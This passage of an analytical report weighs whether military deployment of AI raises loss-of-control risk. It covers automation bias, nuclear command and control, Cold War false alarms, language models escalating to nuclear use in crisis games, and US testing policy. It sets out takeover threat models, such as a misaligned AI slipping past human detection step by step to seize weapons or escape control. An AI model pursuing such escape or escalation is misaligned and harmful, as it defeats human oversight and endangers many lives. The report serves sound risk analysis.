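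The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6 per cent). The public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging, provided that a military's statements about its testing are accurate.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of machines. That figure seems much too high, because only about half of the AI advice was correct, so roughly nine in ten people who received correct advice would have had to reject it. More likely, the measure counts everyone who kept their answer, including people who had already answered correctly. Kahn and colleagues concede that the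 measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from other reasons for keeping an answer, such as confidence in it.

The experiment is a good sign for military training, but it is weak evidence of how people would act in a war room on the first day of a campaign. The cadets were students in their early twenties, nobody's life depended on their answers, and they faced ten aircraft instead of hundreds of targets. They also started with an advantage, getting 77 per cent of their practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 per cent, although the researchers tried to adjust for this in their model. The researchers surveyed the public before chatbots became widespread.

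Two other differences matter more. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but a Maven analyst may see the yellow box first and never form an independent view. The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, following a wrong recommendation. It could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If some staff in the Minab case were waiting for Maven to flag old intelligence, they made an error of omission.

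Better software may not solve this, because users of a consistently accurate system can come to see checking it as a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Lauren Kahn, who led the cadet study, is more hopeful in her essay *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025). She agrees that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but argues that armed forces may handle the problem better than companies because they can train and test their users and impose procedures on them. The cadet results fit this argument. The argument also implies that a commander who demands a thousand strikes a day can undo much of that training by leaving too little time to use it.

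### Does conflict raise both the chance and the harm?

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) directly tests the idea that war makes loss of control more likely and worse. It studies civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts other than direct war between great powers, and proposes three ways such conflicts could increase the expected harm.

In war, a government or armed group that is short of time and soldiers may field an AI system it would otherwise have tested for longer. If the war is long, a weakened state may also use AI to replace missing officials in intelligence, coordination and decision-making, which would give a misaligned system more information and power. War also makes a developing failure harder to notice, trace to its cause and stop.

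These pathways correspond closely to terms in the formula for expected deaths. Deployment pressure raises the yearly chance of a control failure, poor detection raises the chance that containment then fails, and wider access raises the number of deaths if it does. Because the formula multiplies these terms, a war that doubled all three would raise expected deaths eightfold.

Kempkey and colleagues call the loss-of-control part of their paper the most speculative of its three parts and decline to put numbers on it. They do not forecast when smaller states or armed groups might obtain AI systems capable enough to pose the danger, though all of the pathways depend on this. Each pathway could also turn out to be weak. Commanders generally want predictable weapons, AI that helps officials without replacing them could leave oversight intact, and AI monitoring could make failures easier to see.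 Kempkey and colleagues also warn that they may be counting one cause, the spread of AI capabilities, several times.

The paper therefore makes the argument plausible but doesn't confirm it. It also compares one kind of war with another, so it can't show whether a system in a war zone is more dangerous than one in a frontier lab.

### Could an AI get weapons anyway?

Some people who worry about AI takeover think military access makes little difference. They argue that an AI system clever enough to seize a warship and use it for its own ends could also break into other computers, persuade people to help it or put a gun in the hands of a civilian robot. On this view, the danger arises when somebody builds a system that can form and carry out such plans, and starting on a commercial server with no connection to weapons would slow it down only a little.

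The argument against treating military deployment as the highest-stakes setting is stronger for extinction than for war. To survive without people, an AI system would need to keep power stations running and make new chips. Skill with weapons helps little with either task, so a military system has no obvious advantage in the hardest part of an extinction scenario.

Each obstacle to seizing weapons delays an AI system and gives people another chance to notice. Suppose that a system must complete six steps to seize weapons and use them, and that people have a 20 per cent chance of catching it at each one. It would succeed about 26 per cent of the time. If a military role let it skip three steps, such as gaining entry to a secure network, it would succeed about 51 per cent of the time. But if the system were so capable that people had only a 1 per cent chance of catching it at each step, it would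 succeed about 94 per cent of the time without the military role and 97 per cent with it.

So the disagreement is partly about how capable the system is. The obstacles are small for a system far better than its human opponents at hacking and deception, but they matter a great deal for one that people can still catch. People may well be able to catch the first dangerous systems, which is a good reason not to remove the obstacles early.

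The objection also assumes that the system has a plan. A malfunctioning system would not seek out weapons, so the harm it does depends largely on what it can already reach. Those who see military deployment as the highest-stakes setting are therefore mostly right about deviations. They are also right about one important kind of bounded loss of control, in which errors by opposing forces lead to a war that neither side wanted, because such a war usually requires weapons already in place.

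If misalignment causes a bounded loss of control, whether military deployment is the highest-stakes setting depends on the system's abilities. Military access would greatly increase the damage a moderately capable system could do, but a very capable one could do enormous damage through civilian networks alone.

The objection is mostly right about strict loss of control, because a permanent, worldwide loss would probably require an AI that could get past ordinary barriers to weapons. Nuclear forces are the main exception, because even a malfunction in them could kill hundreds of millions of people.

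## How much does AI near nuclear weapons change the answer?

The worst case for military AI is a nuclear war. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, asked which military uses of AI could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world within a few years. They doubted that swarms of autonomous weapons could do so soon, partly because armed forces could not buy enough of them. That argument is weaker now, because it relied on a 2019 forecast that about 2,000 attack drones would be sold worldwide in a decade, and Ukraine alone now builds drones by the million. Nuclear weapons easily pass their threshold. The US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, not counting deaths from any famine caused by smoke blocking the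 sun. Scientists still dispute how bad that famine would be.

Nuclear war was possible long before modern AI, so it counts in a ranking of loss-of-control risk only to the extent that losing control of an AI system would make it more likely.

### What AI could do in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. US doctrine divides it into five functions, and AI could be used in each. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) sets out these functions. Shanahan is a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that first used AI to analyse drone video.

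| Function | What it covers | A possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predicting when a missile part will fail |
| Planning | Preparing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Choosing a cruise missile's route to its target |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, targets and world events | Combining satellite and radar data into a warning of attack |
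| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting on whether to use the weapons | Summarising intelligence and drafting options for the leader |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop, disable or destroy weapons | Passing on or executing a launch order |

An AI system could launch weapons by itself only if it had a role in force direction. The nearest known example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. Maas and colleagues describe it as semi-automatic. Once someone switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the Soviet arsenal if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators remained part of the process. Perimeter was not AI in the modern sense. Leaders who are sure their country can retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain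 warning, which was a reasonable argument for the system.

A system that filters warnings or briefs a national leader can shape what the leader believes, even if it can't launch anything. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of a chain in which AI processes all the satellite and radar data without human involvement, then sends the leader a confident recommendation. A human would still be in the loop, but would have no other information to judge the recommendation by.

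Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. An analyst might use a language model for a report on another subject, and that report might then feed into a nuclear assessment without anyone mentioning the model. He therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This rule would take little effort to adopt, but analysts could follow it only if they knew which of the reports they relied on involved AI.

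### Six routes to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. The most direct is for a state to give AI the authority to launch, or to let it draw up target lists that nobody checks. AI could also leave leaders with less time to decide, by speeding up a conflict or merely by making them believe the enemy's AI is fast. It could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as a power grid or an intelligence network. It could flood leaders with false information, perhaps for a third state that wants two others to fight. Attackers could use it to break into nuclear command systems. Finally, it could find missile submarines and mobile launchers that had been safe because they were hidden, which would make a first strike more tempting.

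In several of these cases the AI does what its owner wants. If a navy's software tracks enemy submarines so well that the enemy panics and strikes first, nobody has lost control of the software. The same is true when a government uses AI to forge a video. A cyberattack would be a loss of control if a model carried it out against its developers' wishes, but people would have lost control of the model in the lab, before the harm reached the nuclear forces.

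The nuclear risks that best fit loss of control are giving AI the authority to launch weapons and failures of AI in systems outside nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives an example of the second. Suppose a state lets an AI system attack satellites during a conventional war, and the satellites turn out to support the enemy's nuclear forces too. The enemy could take the attack as the start of a nuclear one. This would be a loss of control if the AI had exceeded its instructions, but not if its commanders had failed to think through what they had authorised.

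Maas and colleagues do not estimate probabilities for these routes, which they draw largely from other scholars' scenarios. Cold War false alarms provide some real evidence, but only about a few of the routes.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979, a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack ran on a live US warning computer. Screens at several command centres showed a massive strike under way. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no sign of missiles, and concluded within minutes that the attack was not real.

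In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false counts of incoming missiles into messages from the US warning centre to other commands. Bomber crews started their engines. But the counts kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the warning centre's own sensors detected no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

In September 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely detect the launch of one US missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm before ground radar could confirm that nothing was coming. He reasoned that an American attack would not begin with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new satellite system.

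All three alarms came from malfunctions in situation monitoring, and none involved modern AI. In the two American cases, people could check the warning against a source that the fault had not affected. In the Soviet case, no such source was available in time, so the outcome depended much more on one man's judgment. The alarms support Maas and colleagues' worry about bad information reaching leaders who have little time, but they aren't evidence either way about AI-made forgeries, cyberattacks or submarine hunting.

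*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have treated the 1979 tape as a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains all the data a real attack would produce. This depends on where the AI gets its data. An AI that read only the computer running the tape would have been fooled, but one that also had a direct feed from the radars might have noticed the contradiction faster than the officers did. Designers should therefore keep a source of information that a single fault can't corrupt, whether a person or a machine compares the sources.

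AI could reduce the number of false alarms and still make a war by false alarm more likely. The yearly chance of such a war is roughly the number of false alarms per year multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on one. If an AI filter removes nine in ten false alarms and leaders become five times as likely to act on the rest, the chance of such a war halves. If they become twenty times as likely, it doubles. Some increase is plausible because people check a machine less when it is consistently right, which is called automation bias. Nobody knows how large the increase would be among people deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

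### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have also tested how language models choose when playing or advising national leaders. These tests are most relevant to the decision-making function, where a model might draft options for a real leader.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and influential experiment in which eight simulated nations, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models from the GPT-4 generation, and all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Most did so even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

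*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting its one game against itself as two. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14 plays, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9.

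GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of six plays without a deadline, but in all eight plays with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

A player reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. A rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents, changed both to all-out war. These two cases are the closest the games come to a loss of control, and they show how much more dangerous a malfunction is once leaders have already escalated.

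In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models separate multiple-choice questions instead of running a game, and found far less nuclear use than Payne did. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The escalation scenarios offered five choices: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. They varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

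Nuclear use made up under 2 per cent of each model's escalation answers, and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Such differences aren't necessarily errors, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

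The rate of nuclear use in this benchmark is lower than in Payne's results partly because he counted whole games, which gave each player many chances to use a weapon. A model with a 1.9 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 26 per cent of games of average length (16 turns). Payne's rates were 64 to 86 per cent. The rest of the gap is probably because models in his games could choose among several limited kinds of nuclear strike and faced an opponent who escalated too.

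The models' answers to the benchmark also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency alone is not reassuring, because Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

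### Does telling a model to be careful solve the problem?

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that these results are less alarming than they look. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They then added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions fell to zero. Nearly eliminating the randomness of the model's output cut the score by 48 per cent, while giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

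The drop to zero was small, because the original prompt led to only 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per game, or about six in total across eight nations and ten games. The nations still escalated during the two weeks, though less than under the original prompt. Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and acknowledge that others might respond differently.

They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result does show that some of the escalation in these games comes from careless prompting, which a competent staff could fix. But a model that escalates much less after one added instruction might escalate more after another. In the later benchmark, the sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

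Advice that leads to less escalation is also not always better. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the simulated nations achieved their other aims. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models, because its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. A real government that relies on deterrence would want an adviser to recognise this problem without concluding that the government should use nuclear weapons.

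None of these experiments estimates the chance of a nuclear war. Real leaders have advisers, fear for their own families and can ask for more time or information, whereas the benchmark allowed only fixed choices. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether experts would threaten nuclear force less often than the models did. The experiments are more useful for judging whether a model is fit to brief a leader, since a staff officer who recommended a nuclear threat one day and diplomacy the next, with no change in the facts, would be unfit for that job.

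### Would any leader hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the strongest sceptical case. Politicians rarely doubt their own judgment, and it is hard to imagine one giving up the most important decision of their life. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power, and in China the authority to launch rests with one man. The military need is also weak. AI helps armies find and strike thousands of moving targets quickly, but nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. There is also no data from real nuclear wars to train a system on.

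Submarines strengthen this argument. A country needs to launch on warning only if it fears losing its weapons in a first strike. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, but submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a country that relies on them can wait until it is certain of an attack. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines. However, AI might help an enemy locate them, which would weaken the argument.

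Sceptics make a convincing case that governments are unlikely to automate nuclear launch, although Perimeter shows that a government will go some way towards doing so if it fears that an attack would kill its leaders. Their case is much weaker for AI that filters and interprets warnings, because a leader can take all the credit for a decision and still depend on software to describe the situation. AI Frontiers accepts that AI could lead humans into war through arms races, misperception and speed. It warns, for example, that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the time for verifying an attack from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to under 10.

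States have also promised to keep people in control. The United States, Britain and France have each done so, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi together affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some such commitment.

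The American and French promises cover all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision, which could include assessing a warning, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. That statement is also non-binding, and Shanahan notes that it is unclear whether later governments will follow through. He adds that the original draft of a US-led declaration on military AI contained the broader wording, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. So the US-China commitment covers automated launch, which neither country seems to want, but not the AI briefings and warning filters that armed forces are more likely to adopt. Other states would struggle to verify even this narrow promise, because satellites can't show what software a command centre is running.

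### Is a small chance of a huge loss enough?

One objection to ranking risks by expected harm is that a frightening enough story can dominate the ranking. This objection is weaker for nuclear weapons than for speculative technologies because nuclear weapons exist, governments have made detailed plans to use them, and warning systems have failed several times.

It is hard to work out how much of the danger comes from AI. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war by false alarm is 1 in 10,000 per year without AI, and that such a war would kill 285 million people, as in the 1962 plan. The expected loss is 28,500 deaths a year. If AI raised the chance by a tenth, it would add 2,850 expected deaths a year, but if it caught errors that people miss and lowered the chance by a tenth, it would prevent the same number. Only the death toll in this calculation comes from a real estimate. A ranking that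 attributed all 28,500 deaths to military AI would include a risk that existed before it.

Nuclear forces put the military first in a worst-case ranking of malfunctions, but its place is less clear for strict loss of control. Some analysts cited by Maas and colleagues expect humanity to survive even a nuclear war that killed more than 90 per cent of people, though others think the survivors might never recover. In a ranking by expected harm, the military's place depends mostly on what states use AI for. If a state gave AI the authority to launch, a single malfunction could start a war with nobody able to stop it, and even a very small chance of that would be a strong reason to put the military first. If states use AI only to filter warnings and brief leaders, the added risk could be large, small or even negative, and there isn't yet enough evidence to say which.

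## Are armed forces cautious adopters of AI?

People who think military AI gets too much attention often argue that armed forces adopt it cautiously. Commanders want weapons they can control, because one they can't control could kill their own troops or start a battle they didn't choose. Doctrine makes particular people responsible for each use of force. Weapons have to pass formal tests before units receive them, and bureaucracy slows the rest of the process. A software company can release a faulty agent and fix it a few days later, but an army that did the same with missiles would soon get people killed.

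If all this is true, a military AI system should have a lower yearly chance of a control failure than a civilian one, but the number of deaths a failure could cause would stay the same. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, which publishes far more of its rules and audits than other military powers.

### Obedient to whom?

American leaders do ask for controllable systems. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is very similar to what safety researchers mean by control.

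The order also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. The motive is reasonable, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a tool during a war. But the supplier may also be the first to learn that its model has a dangerous flaw, and the wording does not make clear whether the supplier could withdraw the model before officials agreed.

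In January, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told officials to use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and required contracts to permit "any lawful use". A model that refuses less is more obedient from day to day, but a refusal is one of the few things that might interrupt a mistaken order.

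US rules require anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The rules give commanders a strong reason to distrust unproven software and let superiors punish violations. But commanders can follow the rules without knowing whether the software will fail, so the rules' value depends on what tests can reveal.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

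The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can allow a weapon to pick its own targets, although people often assume that the directive requires a human in the loop.

An official applying the directive must first decide whether it covers the system. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use in battle, but excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and anything that is not a weapon system.

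The next step is to decide whether the weapon is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "all tanks of this model" does not. A missile that an operator sends after that formation is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area for any tank of the model is autonomous.

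Three senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

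Before development, the reviewers check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. They also check that operators understand it and can deactivate its functions, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. A weapon that later changes substantially, for example in its algorithms or its intended targets, must go through both reviews again.

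| System | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that pursues a tank chosen by an operator | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No, because the directive exempts this kind of defence |
| Drone that finds and attacks any tank of a certain model | Yes |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | No, if an operator keeps control over which targets to select |
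| AI that attacks computer networks | No, because the directive doesn't apply |

If there is an urgent military need, a reviewer can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior reviews. The directive's testing rules would still apply, but no senior official would have to confirm that the testers had followed them.

The directive sets serious controls on the weapons it covers, but it leaves out several systems that matter for loss of control. It doesn't apply to cyberattack, one of the abilities that worry safety researchers most. It also doesn't require senior review of targeting software such as Maven as long as operators choose the targets, even if they choose in a hurry. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software-driven process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of the gap, but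 also send many more systems to the same few reviewers.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are in practice, or whether they have stopped any dangerous weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in the review process.

The directive may also change. Trump's June order gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and required annual reviews after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, expressing concern about any rapid rewrite and asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. No new version appears to have become public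 by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest available for judging US policy.

### Why learning systems are hard to test

Military test and evaluation has several stages. Engineers first verify that a system meets its specification and validate that a system built to that specification would do the job. Developmental testers then look for faults under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, often against people playing the enemy. US law requires this stage before major weapons programmes enter full production. An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves test plans for major programmes and reports its findings to Congress.

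This process suits a missile whose design stays the same for ten years much better than it suits software trained on data. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a system that failed once in 1,000 uses would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). If a new version arrives every 30 days, they need to run 100 trials a day without a failure and start again with each version.

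Testers can easily put 3,000 questions to a language model automatically. It is harder to find questions like those a tired officer would ask in a war, and experts who can mark the answers. For a missile, 3,000 live firings are impractical, so testers rely on simulation. In both cases, the calculation assumes that the tests represent real use, and an enemy will try to make that assumption false. US Marines, for example, once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

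DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found in its Air Combat Evolution programme that AI agents did not perform in a real aircraft as they had in simulation. In 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. But the simulation gave the software perfect information about its opponent's position and allowed head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in pilots' training. The programme began flying AI agents in a modified F-16 in December 2022, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

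This episode partly supports the claim that armed forces are cautious, since safety pilots sat in the cockpit and the team had time to find and fix the differences. It also shows that a perfect record in simulation is weak evidence of real performance. A military that fielded the 2020 software because of its five wins would have discovered the differences in combat.

Retraining is another difficulty, because fixing one fault can create others. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) mentions autonomous cars that, after being trained on crash data, swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often. Testers therefore need to repeat old tests after every update. The directive rightly requires further testing after changes, but testers need enough staff and time to do it.

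### How much did the Pentagon cut its testing office?

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink. Published figures for the cut range from about half to three-quarters. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had employed 94 people, 82 of them civilians. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, instead counted 126 authorised civilian posts. Some of those posts were presumably vacant.

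| What is counted | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff in post | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilian staff in post | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Programmes the office oversees | 265 | 173 | 35% |

Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives a staffing cut of about 74 per cent, which is closest to the fall in authorised posts, and a budget cut of nearly 80 per cent. The number of people in the office roughly halved, while the number of programmes fell by a third. Each remaining employee now covers about 3.8 programmes instead of 2.8, and the office no longer covers the 92 programmes that left its list.

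Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions in the Pentagon's testing-oversight office that did not help get the best weapons to troops quickly. The individual services also still run their own tests. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. But according to Scanlon, the auditors linked the staff cuts to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", including in effectiveness.

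A second assessment is most useful when the first comes from an organisation that wants the weapon. The services have promised these systems to commanders and to Congress, so they have reasons to interpret ambiguous results favourably. Outsiders can also check less than before. By August 2026, the office had moved its public reports, including some that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Pentagon identity card. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to search the reports for weaknesses. That danger is real, but the restriction also keeps the information from voters and independent experts.

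### The evidence that adoption is slow

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives the most detailed account of why AI spreads slowly through the US military. Studying autonomous drones, he finds eight barriers: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing and evaluation requirements, the complexity of integration, and oversight constraints.

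The drones would have technical problems even if everyone wanted them. A small drone can't carry a powerful computer, and the best object-recognition models that run on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. The military also lacks good training data. An Army project manager said in 2024 that its data was scattered and unlabelled.

The cultural and bureaucratic barriers are easier to blame on people. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. The Replicator programme, which the Biden administration started in 2023, was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Officials who worked on it told Steckler that one cause of the shortfall was that the programme depended on the services' existing money and contracts.

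Hegseth's strategy ran into trouble too. In January 2026 he gave seven flagship AI projects six months to produce initial demonstrations. One of them, Agent Network, is building AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the July deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

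But software can spread much faster than drones. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 to 1,000 a day, and that adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon did not increase its testing capacity to match.

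Steckler expects software-only tools to face many of the same obstacles as drones, though he agrees that they are easier to build and scale. That ease matters for loss of control because general-purpose models are delivered as software. The slow procurement of aircraft and ships offers little protection against a model that a supplier can install over a network.

### Is slowness the same as caution?

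A cautious organisation delays a system to check it. Complicated contracts or factories that can't make the parts can also cause delays, but waiting for a part doesn't make a system safer. Only two of Steckler's eight barriers, testing and oversight, exist mainly to catch mistakes.

Steckler's best example of the difference is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. It soon became clear that the combination did not make units more effective, and some units left their drones behind when they deployed to combat. The Army still continued until 2025. Steckler says his squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the idea. He blames a culture that rewards people for persisting and reporting success, and gives junior officers few ways to report problems.

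The same habits would be dangerous with an unreliable AI system. Its daily users would notice the faults first, but they might have little to gain from reporting them. Such an organisation could take ten years to adopt a bad system and then keep using it for another ten.

Slow approval can also delay fixes. Military software generally needs an "authority to operate", a formal permission to run on a network, which can take months to get. If a fix to a model needs similar permission, troops may keep using the faulty version while they wait. Shortening the process could therefore make a system safer, provided someone still tests the fix.

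Two former officials, Plumb and Horowitz (2025), similarly argue in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the Pentagon is stuck in experiments, and that it is a mistake to treat speed and responsible use as opposites. Their main example is a programme for linking sensors, commanders and weapons, which technologists and military users developed together. It produced a basic working version in 18 months and spread worldwide six months later. Plumb used to run the office that led the programme, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but the argument is plausible because soldiers are more likely to adopt a tool they trust, and good testing can build that trust.

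### The order to hurry

Hegseth's January strategy is the clearest evidence against the view that armed forces adopt AI cautiously. He wrote that "speed wins" and that leaders must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers".

He did not define alignment. If he meant it in the usual AI sense, he was accepting that some systems will not behave as intended. He may instead have meant agreement between offices, since the sentence appears in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates. Either way, he was telling officials not to wait for more certainty.

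Fielding a tool before testing is finished can save lives. Suppose a tool would save 20 soldiers a month, and an extra month of testing has a one in ten chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 50 people. Waiting would mean 20 more deaths, while the test would save 5 lives on average, so the commander should field the tool now. If the flaw would instead kill 1,000 people, the test would save 100 lives on average, and skipping it would be reckless. Hegseth's sentence doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it is much easier to defend for a maintenance planner than for targeting software.

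One of the two measures that put the policy into practice is a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute. It can't waive the law on operational testing of major programmes, but the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are department policy rather than law. Whether the board could waive those rules, or has tried to, is not public.

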